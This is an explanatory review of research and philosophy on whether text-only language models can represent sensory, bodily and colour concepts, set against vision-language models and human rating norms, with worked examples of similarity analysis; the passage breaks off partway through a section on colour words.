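# Do language models need senses? How text-only and multimodal models represent sensory, bodily and social concepts

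## What is compared, and how

People can see, smell, touch and pick a flower. A language model trained only on text has processed the word "flower" in an enormous number of sentences, but it has never encountered flowers in any other form. It may lack nothing that matters, since people write a great deal about flowers. Or it may lack knowledge of how a petal looks, how much fainter a daisy smells than a lily, or something so obvious to anyone who can see that nobody writes it down.

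Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, also use the example of flowers. They suggest that text can convey that flowers are pleasant, because people write about them in pleasant terms. A flower's scent, silky feel and appearance, which a person combines into one category, may be much harder to recover from patterns in how words occur together.

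The "sensory grounding hypothesis", a convenient label for an idea with no settled name, is that no system can fully acquire some concepts without perceptual or bodily experience. If so, models trained only on text should represent those concepts differently. Grounding is a link between a word, or a state inside a system, and the thing in the world that it is about. In this debate, the link usually runs through perception or action. The philosophical argument, best known in Stevan Harnad's 1990 version, is older than these models, but researchers can now compare language models trained with images to those trained without them. The main kind of multimodal model in these experiments is the vision-language model, which is trained on images as well as text.

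### Three claims under one label

The claim that language models need senses may mean only that text-only and multimodal models represent some concepts differently. This difference claim is weak and almost certain to be true for some concepts, because nearly any further training changes a model's internal numbers. The more interesting questions are how large the change is and which words it affects.

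The more specific gradient claim is that the difference grows with a concept's sensory or bodily content. Embodied concepts, such as "rough", "kick" and "hunger", draw on the senses, bodily action or sensations inside the body. If the claim is right, a model's representations of them should change more than those of "justice" or "Tuesday" when visual data is added to its training. A general side effect of extra training would not easily produce that pattern, so this claim is the best suited to experimental testing.

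The necessity claim is that a system without perception cannot have the concept at all, or cannot have all of it. Existing models provide only indirect evidence about this. If a text-only model misjudges how strongly a flower smells, more text might correct the error. If it judges every smell correctly, a defender of necessity can reply that it reproduces what people write about smells without having a concept of any. Xu and colleagues, whose title sounds like support for necessity, make a milder claim. They allow that language alone might in the limit yield this knowledge, but object that learning it this way is inefficient. They estimate that the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would take a person about 20,000 years to read. Even if they are right about the inefficiency, it would not show that learning from text alone is impossible.

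### Words as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table inside the model gives each token a vector, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from the surrounding tokens to every token's vector, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vectors. Training adjusts all the model's numbers, including those in the table, to improve these predictions. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single number, but words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors.

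Any such vector is a representation, and experimenters must choose which to examine. The starting table holds one fixed vector per token, while later layers hold vectors that depend on the sentence. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote three natural sentences for each set of sensory adjectives and averaged the last-layer vectors across the three sentences.

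The usual measure of likeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they differ only in length. Yang and colleagues applied the measure to triples such as "small", "little" and "big", and scored a model as correct if "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". This is difficult for a model that relies on context alone, because "small" and "big" appear in nearly the same sentences and the model is likely to give them similar vectors.

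### Ratings from people

Judging whether a model represents "flower" accurately requires a standard. Psychologists have published norms, which are average ratings for thousands of words, and three sets of them recur throughout this research.

*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) reports ratings of 39,707 words and phrases by 3,500 people, covering the senses and the body. For the senses, people answered "To what extent do you experience WORD" on separate scales from 0 to 5 for sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. For action, they answered "To what extent do you experience WORD by performing an action with the", followed by each of five body regions: foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and torso. Each word therefore has eleven scores. "Rainbow" scores 4.68 for sight and zero for every other sense,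 while "blink" scores 4.75 for the head and zero for the other body regions. The average word scores 2.90 for sight and 0.32 for taste, and sight is the strongest sense for about three quarters of the vocabulary.

The Glasgow norms mostly cover other properties of words. In *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), 829 people rated 5,553 words on nine scales, and each person who rated a word used all nine. Three scales concern emotion: how exciting or calming a word is, how good or bad, and how much in control it makes a person feel. Others concern the size of the thing, its association with male or female behaviour, how easily a mental image of it comes to mind, and how far the senses can experience it. Ratings on the last two scales are strongly correlated (0.91), although the questions differ.

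The standard source for concreteness alone is *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. More than four thousand people rated how concrete each word's meaning was for them, from 1 (abstract, based on language) to 5 (concrete, based on experience). The instructions gave the examples of "couch", which one can teach by pointing, "sweet", which one can teach by handing someone sugar, and "justice", which one has to teach with other words. Raters were also told to consider all the senses and their own actions, but their answers mostly followed sight and touch. For example, "deafening" scored 1.41 for concreteness, among the most abstract words in the set, although it had scored the full 5.00 for hearing in an earlier set of ratings. Sorting words by concreteness to test the gradient claim therefore largely means sorting them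 by what people can see and handle.

All three instruments average what a couple of dozen raters per word report about their experience. These ratings still capture something about meaning. According to *Sensorimotor distance*, the distance between two words' Lancaster profiles predicts people's similarity judgments about as well as other standard measures do, for both abstract and concrete words.

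### Comparing two systems that share no units

Representational similarity analysis compares relations between words, because a model's vector of several thousand numbers cannot be compared directly with a human profile of eleven numbers. The experimenter calculates the distance between every pair of words in each system, then checks whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order. Xu and colleagues use pasta, noodles and roses to show why relations matter. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, so comparing smell ratings alone would miss that pasta is more similar to noodles.

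Here is the procedure on four words, with invented ratings for sight, smell and taste on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Word | People (sight, smell, taste) | Model (sight, smell, taste) |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 5, 5, 0 | 4, 2, 1 |
| pasta | 4, 3, 5 | 4, 2, 5 |
| noodles | 4, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 5 |
| justice | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

Each row is a short vector. The distance between two words is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their ratings. For rose and pasta in the human ratings, the differences are 1, 2 and −5, so the squares add up to 30 and the distance is 5.48. The four words make six pairs, and the number in brackets is each pair's rank from nearest to farthest.

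| Pair | People | Model | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta, noodles | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0 |
| rose, noodles | 4.58 (2) | 4.12 (4) | 4 |
| rose, pasta | 5.48 (3) | 4.00 (3) | 0 |
| noodles, justice | 5.83 (4) | 5.48 (5) | 1 |
| rose, justice | 6.40 (5) | 3.00 (2) | 9 |
| pasta, justice | 6.56 (6) | 5.74 (6) | 0 |

The last step is a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which uses only the order of the items. It is 1 when the two orders agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If no items are tied, the formula is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of items. With D = 14 and n = 6, the correlation is 0.60.

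Most of the shortfall comes from one pair. The invented model gives "rose" a smell rating of only 2, which places it closer to "justice" than to "pasta". Raising that rating to 5 increases the correlation to about 0.93.

Published studies do the same on a larger scale, but they differ in what they compare and how they measure similarity. Xu and colleagues computed distances from ratings, separately for sensory, motor and other scales. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity between the models' own vectors in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. The choice of words matters at least as much as the choice of measure. If half the words are foods and half are legal terms, any system that can tell food from law will score well, even if it has no information about taste.

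A probe tests whether a model's vectors contain a particular piece of information. It is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property from the vectors without changing the model. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models program code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, and trained probes to recover the number of rectangles from the vectors. A probe can perform well by using surface patterns in the text, so they trained the same probes on a model with random weights as a control. Only the improvement over this control counts as evidence of what the model has learned.

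Even then, the model may not use the information. Testing whether it does requires interfering with the model's processing. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to find the direction in vector space that separates the average text vector from the average image vector, delete the component along it while the model works on a purely verbal task, and see whether performance changes.

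### Three ways of adding vision

The way engineers add images to a model determines whether its handling of text can change, so this is the first detail to look for in any study.

In contrastive training, two networks are trained together, one to turn images into vectors and the other to turn captions into vectors. Given a batch of matching pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for all the mismatches. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its text network was trained only on this matching task, so images strongly shaped every vector it produces for a word. But it was trained on captions instead of books, and it was never trained to predict the next word, as ordinary language models are. When CLIP is compared with a text-only model, the two therefore differ in training text and task as well as in exposure to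 images.

Most open vision-language models are built the cheaper way, by attaching an image encoder to an already trained language model. A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process in the same way as tokens, and the combined model is then trained on questions about pictures. LLaVA, built on the language model Vicuna, is an early and much-studied example. This training can change how the model handles text only if it updates the language model's own weights, as it did in LLaVA.

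Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision by training new layers to carry image information into the existing Llama 3.1, and deliberately left the language model's parameters unchanged to preserve its text abilities. According to a user's repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the added layers act only when there is an image. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news item on the release, reports that the new model responds to text alone exactly as the old one does. Comparing the two on text should therefore show no difference. Qin and colleagues nevertheless included two such Llama pairs among their seven, and the vision versions did better on a test made up entirely of text. If the language weights really are identical, images cannot be the reason, and the cause must be something else, perhaps a later round of tuning or a difference in software. A similarly small gap in another pair is therefore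 weak evidence that images made the difference.

Engineers can also train a model on text and images together from the start, so that visual data can shape its word vectors throughout training. Early evidence indicates that this has little effect on overall language ability. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports models trained on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of multimodal data. Adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well the models predicted text, with a small gain on one test corpus and a slight loss on another. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in whether the visual content is present. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were close at every model size, although the runs with images did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense. These results don't settle the gradient claim,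 because an average over 15 benchmarks could easily hide a change confined to words for textures and smells.

### Why matched pairs

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4, a multimodal model, with GPT-3.5, a text-only one. If GPT-4's ratings of "flower" are closer to people's, images are one possible reason among many. GPT-4 may also have had more text, more parameters or better tuning, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough for anyone to tell. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they tested whether GPT-4's advantage was largest on the scales most closely tied to sight. The test is sensible, but it still provides only a correlation based on two products.

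A matched pair consists of a text-only model and the vision-language model built from it. Because the two share an architecture and starting weights, comparing them rules out most of the competing explanations for differences between them. Vicuna and LLaVA form one such pair, and the Qwen2.5 language model and Qwen2.5-VL form another. Qin and colleagues used seven pairs, and Yang and colleagues used six.

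Even a matched pair leaves some things uncontrolled. The image stage also adds new text, in the form of captions, questions and answers, and a model might learn about colour from the captions alone. The runs in *More Than Seeing* come closer to isolating sight because only their visual content differs. The image stage may also make a model worse at text in general. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave Vicuna and LLaVA the same multiple-choice questions from general-knowledge and science exams, without images. Vicuna answered 53.87% correctly and LLaVA 39.77%, though the exams don't specifically test sensory knowledge. A vision-language model that does badly on "rough" may therefore just have become worse at text. A fair test needs abstract words alongside the sensory ones, to show whether the change is greater where the gradient claim predicts it.

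The vision-language model must also have learned something from images that is useful for the task. Singh and colleagues dropped LLaVA from their shape-counting study because it scored only 6% even when it was shown the shapes. If they had kept it, its failure on the text version would not have shown whether learning from images carries over to language.

Matched pairs are available only where developers publish both models, which excludes the best-known systems. Nearly all leading commercial models are now multimodal, and their developers release no text-only versions. The proprietary systems in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, are OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded. Kim and colleagues point out that recent models of this kind typically use the same multimodal network for purely verbal questions as for pictures. The clean comparisons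 therefore come from open models, most of them with 7 to 12 billion parameters and nearly all made by attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. It is not yet known whether their results hold for much larger models that learned from images and text together.

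## The argument that some concepts need perception

The argument for the sensory grounding hypothesis joins an old puzzle about how words get their meaning to a claim about what certain concepts consist of. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A text-only model learns only from words and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Patterns among words cannot connect a word to the thing it is about.
3. Some concepts, such as "red" and "hunger", consist partly of perceptual or bodily experience, so no system without the experience has the whole concept.
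4. Therefore a text-only model cannot fully have those concepts.
5. The gap will show in how the model represents such words and in what it does with them.

Step 4 is the necessity claim. Step 5 is a further assumption, without which no experiment on models would bear on the matter.

Steps 2 and 3 are easily confused, but they have different consequences. If patterns among words cannot connect a word to anything, the problem applies to "Tuesday" as much as to "red". The claim about experience singles out sensory and bodily concepts, so only that claim leads to the gradient that experimenters look for.

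### A dictionary with no way out

The puzzle about words is called the symbol grounding problem. The psychologist Harnad (1990) raised it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* against a then-popular theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses or the weather, but Harnad asked how the symbols could be about anything for the system itself.

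Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more strings to look up. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they already speak a language and know the world the writers lived in. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and added in a footnote, three decades before ChatGPT, that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

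His solution starts from the senses. A person who sees many horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, and can use these to judge how alike two horses look. Recognising something as a horse also requires a detector for the features that separate horses from mules, giraffes and everything else. A name attached to such a detector is grounded, and other words can inherit grounding from it. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, the description "horse with stripes" grounds "zebra", and someone who knows the description could recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

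Most words, then, need no direct experience. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word is linked to the words that define it. A reader can learn many new words from definitions, but not the whole dictionary, because some definitions are circular. The aim is to find the smallest set of words from which all the others could be learned through definitions alone. On this view, a system with no grounded words would have trouble with every word, but a modest grounded vocabulary could let it learn nearly all the others from descriptions, including "justice".

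Harnad's argument may not apply to language models, because they are neural networks and his target was systems with explicit rules. He considered it an advantage of networks that they escape the problem as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems, and he proposed them as the mechanism for learning to recognise horses. But the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that replacing symbols with vectors makes no difference here, because a text-only model still connects numbers only to other numbers, as the older systems connected symbols only to other symbols.

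In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad accepts that language models pass the purely verbal version of Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse as a person would. But he calls this cheating, because the models draw on more text than any person could read, written by people whose own words are grounded. He thinks real grounding requires a robot's ability to recognise things and act on them, a standard that pictures alone would not meet either.

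### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models. They hold that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected it to be found out when someone asked a question about an object it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult.

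This prediction has held up badly for language models. By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out, models often gave plausible answers to such questions. A defender can reply that the models have read about coconuts and catapults, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people's conversation. That is fair, but it makes the test very hard to run, since few objects are missing from a large collection of text. The defender also concedes that reading about something, without encountering it, can be enough to give sensible answers about it.

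Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Their question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything, which no one could find out through conversation.

### Whether text can reach the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their own answer by separating five things that people call grounding, two of which matter most here. Sensorimotor grounding links the representation of a word to sensory and motor representations in the same system, as when "football" is tied to the feel of a kick. Referential grounding links the representation to the thing itself. They think only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Linking "dog" to an internal image of a dog leaves the problem unsolved, because something still has to make the image be about dogs.

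They set two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from philosophical theories of representation. First, the internal state must carry information about the thing it represents. This is not enough on its own, because smoke carries information about fire, which causes it, but smoke is not a representation and cannot be mistaken. Second, selection or learning must have preserved the state because it carried that information. For example, evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so when one of them fires with no edge present, its response is an error.

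A text-only model may be able to meet these conditions. People's perceptions and actions shape what they write, so text carries information about the world indirectly. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities in the same way. Further training may provide the required history. Developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. In a later summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their most straightforward case. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, and those states affect the moves it predicts.

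The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the earlier conclusion that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. To show why images are not sufficient, it describes a thought experiment in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network is trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights and movements, but the network, like a language model, would have learned only from records of other people's dealings with the world. The paper treats newer robot models, whose training rewards successful actions, as a more interesting case.

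The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, gives a shorter argument for a similar view of reference. Someone who knows Barack Obama only from newspapers can still think about him, because a chain of other speakers connects their use of the name to Obama. If language models can refer at all, Chalmers sees no reason why the same kind of chain could not work for them.

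Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but considers the problem unsolved. A reader commenting on the later summary objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This does not refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, who explicitly do not claim that language models understand anything.

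A bigger limitation here is that the reply settles little about particular concepts. A model's word "lily" might refer to lilies even if the model has almost no information about how they smell. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the imagined recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and they call this a difference of degree. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that no word in a text-only model is about anything, but it does not weaken the gradient claim.

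Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, disputes the argument's assumption that text is only words. Perception begins when an agent is receptive to a signal from its surroundings, such as light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. Yetman argues that human text carries enough information about the world to be such a signal, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. He concludes only that grounding is possible without images or sound, not that these models perceive. Even if he is right, it is unclear how much of any given concept models can acquire from text.

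### Concepts made of experience

The other half of the argument concerns what concepts are. In 1874 the neurologist Carl Wernicke described the concept of a bell as the associated memories of how bells look, feel and sound. The best-known modern version of this idea is the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbols, in which the brain stores partial records of perceptual states, and thinking about a bell partly re-runs them. According to the embodied simulation hypothesis, which applies the same idea to language, people understand "kick" partly by using the brain areas they use to kick.

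The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, reviews evidence from experiments and brain imaging. In one common type of experiment, people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the floor", then see a picture of a nail and decide whether the sentence mentioned it. They generally do better when the pictured nail points the way the sentence implies, vertically for a floor and horizontally for a wall. The sentence does not mention the direction, so readers must have filled it in. Consistent with this, brain imaging shows that reading "kick", "pick" or "lick" produces activity fairly similar to that of moving the foot, hand or tongue. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly*, ask whether multimodal models do anything comparable.

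The evidence is weak in places. A large multi-laboratory study failed to replicate the well-known finding that people respond faster when their hand moves the way a sentence describes. Another study looked for simulation of smells and found none. Most of the research also concerns concrete concepts, such as hammers and nails, with little on abstract ones, such as truth or justice.

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that the evidence was consistent with simulation accompanying understanding without being part of it. To rule this out, researchers have to interfere with the motor system and see whether comprehension suffers. In 2013, Shebani and Pulvermüller had people tap a rhythm with their hands or feet while remembering action words. Hand tapping mainly disrupted memory for words about arm actions, and foot tapping mainly disrupted memory for words about leg actions. In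 an earlier experiment, magnetic pulses to the arm area of the motor cortex made people recognise arm words faster than leg words, and pulses to the leg area had the opposite effect.

Trott reads these results as evidence that the motor system contributes, though he calls this evidence spottier than the evidence that simulation happens. The results also don't show that simulation is necessary. The experiments measured memory for words and how quickly people tell words from non-words, and someone could do worse at either and still understand "kick". Blind people's knowledge of colour counts against the view that understanding a sensory word always requires the matching sense.

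Even if simulation were necessary for people, it might not be for machines. Chalmers distinguishes a strong thesis, that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation, from a weak one, that some do. He thinks the human evidence supports the weak thesis and that concepts such as "two" probably have no sensory part. Barsalou, who defends the strong thesis for people, accepts that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

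### Mary, and thinking without any senses

The standard test case for which concepts a mind without senses would lack is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but has never seen it. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like.

Before leaving her black-and-white room, Mary already knows that red is closer to orange than to green, that ripe tomatoes are red, and which light produces the sensation. She could discuss red accurately and at length. She lacks the experience of seeing red and whatever part of the concept depends on that experience. Knowing how red relates to everything else is therefore different from knowing what it looks like, and a text-only model could in principle have all of the relational knowledge.

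Chalmers uses this distinction to limit the sensory argument. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental imagery. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created fully formed in mid-air who sees nothing and cannot feel his own limbs, but would still affirm that he exists. This man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but isn't using them. Chalmers finds it conceivable that a being without senses could judge that one plus one is two. He takes what is conceivable to be possible unless there is reason to think otherwise, then looks for such reasons. Each one he considers supports only a limited claim, for example that some thinking depends on the body, but pure thinkers would be ruled out only if all thinking did. He calls his case a brisk overview and allows that some hidden link between thought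 and sensing could still turn up.

A pure thinker, one without senses, could think about logic, mathematics, causes and its own existence, and could form abstract hypotheses about the outside world. It could not fully grasp the concepts "red", "painful" or "loud", or perhaps "walking" and "dancing". Chalmers is less sure about space, and suspects that we grasp part of it only through perception. With language, the thinker could acquire many more concepts from other people's words, such as "Obama" and "water", but its concept of "red" would remain partial, as Mary's was in her black-and-white room.

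So Chalmers rejects the argument as a reason to deny that language models can think, but accepts it for a restricted set of concepts. In his slides for a 2023 debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding*, he says that they don't need sensory grounding for thinking and understanding in general, or for good enough performance on cognitive tasks. He says they do need it for some sorts of thinking and understanding.

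The argument depends largely on what it means to "fully" have a concept. If fully having the concept "red" means having seen red, a text-only model can't fully have it by definition, and nothing follows about the model's vectors or answers. A vision-language model may not fully have it either, because it receives a picture as a sequence of numbers, much as it receives a sentence, and nobody knows whether processing those numbers involves any experience. Chalmers considers whether neither sort of model can have sensory concepts, both can, or only the multimodal one can because images play a different role in it. He tentatively favours the view that both can, because a text-only model can process an image file written out as text so well that this might count as a sort of sensing.

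### Hunger is not in the picture

The arguments so far concern sight and other outward-facing senses. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, think this leaves out half of embodiment. A multimodal model can label a photograph of a meal, but it has never needed food. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is the continuous monitoring and control of one's own state. Robotics provides some external embodiment, but multimodal language models have nothing like internal embodiment in the biological sense.

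Kadambi and colleagues treat signals from inside the body as more than an additional sense. An animal must keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits or die, so information about them matters to it in a way that the colour of a wall does not. They argue that these internal states feed into emotion, memory and empathy, and they propose building models that regulate simulated internal variables, with tests designed to match. Their view implies that a model should not be able to grasp "hunger" or "warmth" from photographs, however many it processes, and the same may be true of some social concepts.

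Their evidence about current models is weaker than their account of people. They describe models failing to recognise a human figure from a few dots placed at the joints, which people do easily, and suggest that people succeed by drawing on a sense of their own bodies. But they also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than Gemini 2.0, though a slight rotation could still make it fail. Neither model has a body, and ordinary improvements in training can explain the progress. The claim about hunger is easier to isolate, since the Lancaster norms include a separate scale for sensations inside the body.

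### Whether the gap would show

Even if text-only models lack part of certain concepts, the gap may not be detectable. Chalmers asks whether Mary, after leaving her room, could answer any question about colour that she could not answer before. An ordinary person in her position probably could, but an ideal reasoner who already had all the physical facts might only answer faster. Similarly, if a text-only model received all the information in a multimodal model's images in words, he would expect the two to do equally well on verbal tasks, provided both were powerful enough. In support, he notes that when OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised exams with and without vision, the scores were usually the same or close. However, exams in subjects such as law are a poor test of the effects of lacking sensory experience.

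The computational linguist Ellie Pavlick treats grounding as an empirical question about what models have learned. In a 2022 study that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of one special character stood for a word such as "left" or "northeast". They showed models some of the pairings and tested the models on new ones. The largest, GPT-3, could extend the pattern to unseen grids and directions, and to rotated worlds, while smaller models could not. The rotated worlds matter most because a memorised link between a word and a position would fail there. Patel and Pavlick found something similar for colour.

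If the relations among a model's direction words match the relations among the directions themselves, a few examples are enough to line the two up. Step 5 then fails for such domains, since there is little gap to find. But directions are an easy case because they are defined by how they relate to one another, as colours largely are. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that other domains may show no clear match between how people use words and how things are. The grid experiment does not show whether the words for textures or smells are arranged as neatly.

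### What each position implies

Few of these writers made forecasts about matched pairs of models, but their views have consequences for them.

| Position | Text-only model | The same model after training on images |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | No word is grounded, however fluent the model | Still not grounded without the ability to recognise things and act on them |
| Bender and Koller | Fails when a question goes beyond the patterns in its text | Could improve, since it no longer learns from form alone |
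| Strong embodied simulation | Lacks part of the meaning of words for sensations and actions | Improves on visible things, much less on smell, touch and action |
| Chalmers | Has only part of each sensory concept, but answers as well as its information allows | May gain full sensory concepts; gains on verbal tasks only from new information |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can refer to the world if its training history is right | More information, but no automatic gain in reference |
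| Pavlick | Recovers much of the structure of domains such as space | Little change in that structure |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Lacks both outer and inner experience | Still lacks hunger, warmth and other inner states |

A gap between the two models would not by itself show which of these views is right, because missing information and missing experience can produce the same errors. The most revealing experiment would give the text-only model thorough written descriptions of everything in the images. If it then did as well as the other model on "rough" and "crimson", Chalmers would have been right about performance. A remaining gap would be hard for him to explain and would be the best evidence yet for step 5.

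Other disagreements would remain after any such result. For anyone who thinks that the concept "red" includes the experience of seeing red, a text-only model that answers every question about red perfectly is still in the same position as Mary in her room. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, uses the analogy of a map to say that if people can describe a territory in words, a model might learn the map without knowing the territory, and a test made of words could hardly detect the difference.

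Behavioural tests cannot show whether a model refers to anything, for a different reason. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, reference depends on why training preserved a model's internal states, so two models could give identical answers even if only one of them referred to anything. Researchers could examine how each model was trained and alter its internal states, but the results would be evidence about reference only for someone who already accepts the account.

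Behaviour also would not show whether a model experiences anything. Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands, and thinks current models may do the first without the second. When asked whether they really understand, he answers "mu", the Zen reply that rejects the question, because at some point the dispute is about the word "understand". Requiring the machine to be a robot, as Harnad does, does not solve this problem. He admitted in 1990 that even a machine able to recognise, handle and describe everything its words refer to might still lack subjective meaning, though he thought such a machine was as close as anyone could hope to get.

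## Colour learned from words alone

Some of the best evidence that text carries information about perception comes from colour, even though colour seems to be the concept most likely to require sight. People write about what they see. Red things and orange things appear together in scenes such as sunsets, fires and autumn woods, so the words "red" and "orange" appear near the same other words. A model trained to predict words therefore gives them similar vectors, even if nobody ever writes that red looks like orange.

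Text is a good source for how colours relate to one another but a patchier one for the colours of particular things, because people seldom state the obvious. A writer is more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow, since readers already assume yellow. Researchers call this reporting bias. A model that relied only on how often each colour is mentioned would get bananas wrong, and some smaller language models do answer "green", as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues note in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025).

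### Eighteen colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the vectors of colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text, with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colour. CIELAB's axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow, and the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look. The researchers placed words on the map using a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. A word's position is the average position of the chips given that name, and 18 words were common enough to use. To get a vector for each word, the researchers put it into several hundred plain sentences, like "I have a red skirt", and averaged the results.

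Eighteen words make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues ranked the pairs by similarity in each system and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation like Spearman's. For every two pairs, the orders either match or differ on which pair is more alike, and tau is the share of matches minus the share of differences. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, so its order matched the colour map's about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no model showed a significant correlation.

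The structure is real but weak, and finding much of it doesn't require a large language model. An older method, fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and raw counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17.

A second test looks impressive but is weaker evidence than the ranking of pairs. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each chip's position on the colour map from text vectors. With BERT, the probe explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than it did with shuffled colours. But each chip's vector was the average of the vectors for the names people gave it. Two chips that everybody calls green get the same vector and lie near each other on the map, so the probe can do well as long as the 18 words have different vectors, even if similar colours don't have similar vectors. That probably explains why raw counts did almost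 as well, at 70 to 72 points.

The details of that ranking fit the idea that the signal comes from how people use the words. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched the map less well, and words that describe a wide variety of nouns matched it better. Words that often appear in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" had no advantage. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that people across languages communicate warm colours more efficiently. One explanation for that finding is that the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and their backgrounds cool.

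Abdou and colleagues also ran a preliminary check on VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two early models trained on images or video as well as text. They found no major differences from the text-only models in the relations among basic colours.

### A colour wheel with no fixed top

A model could score perfectly on such a test and still match every colour word to the wrong hue. If six hues are evenly spaced around a circle, and the distance between two hues is the smaller angle between them, then shifting every colour word by 120 degrees leaves all the distances unchanged.

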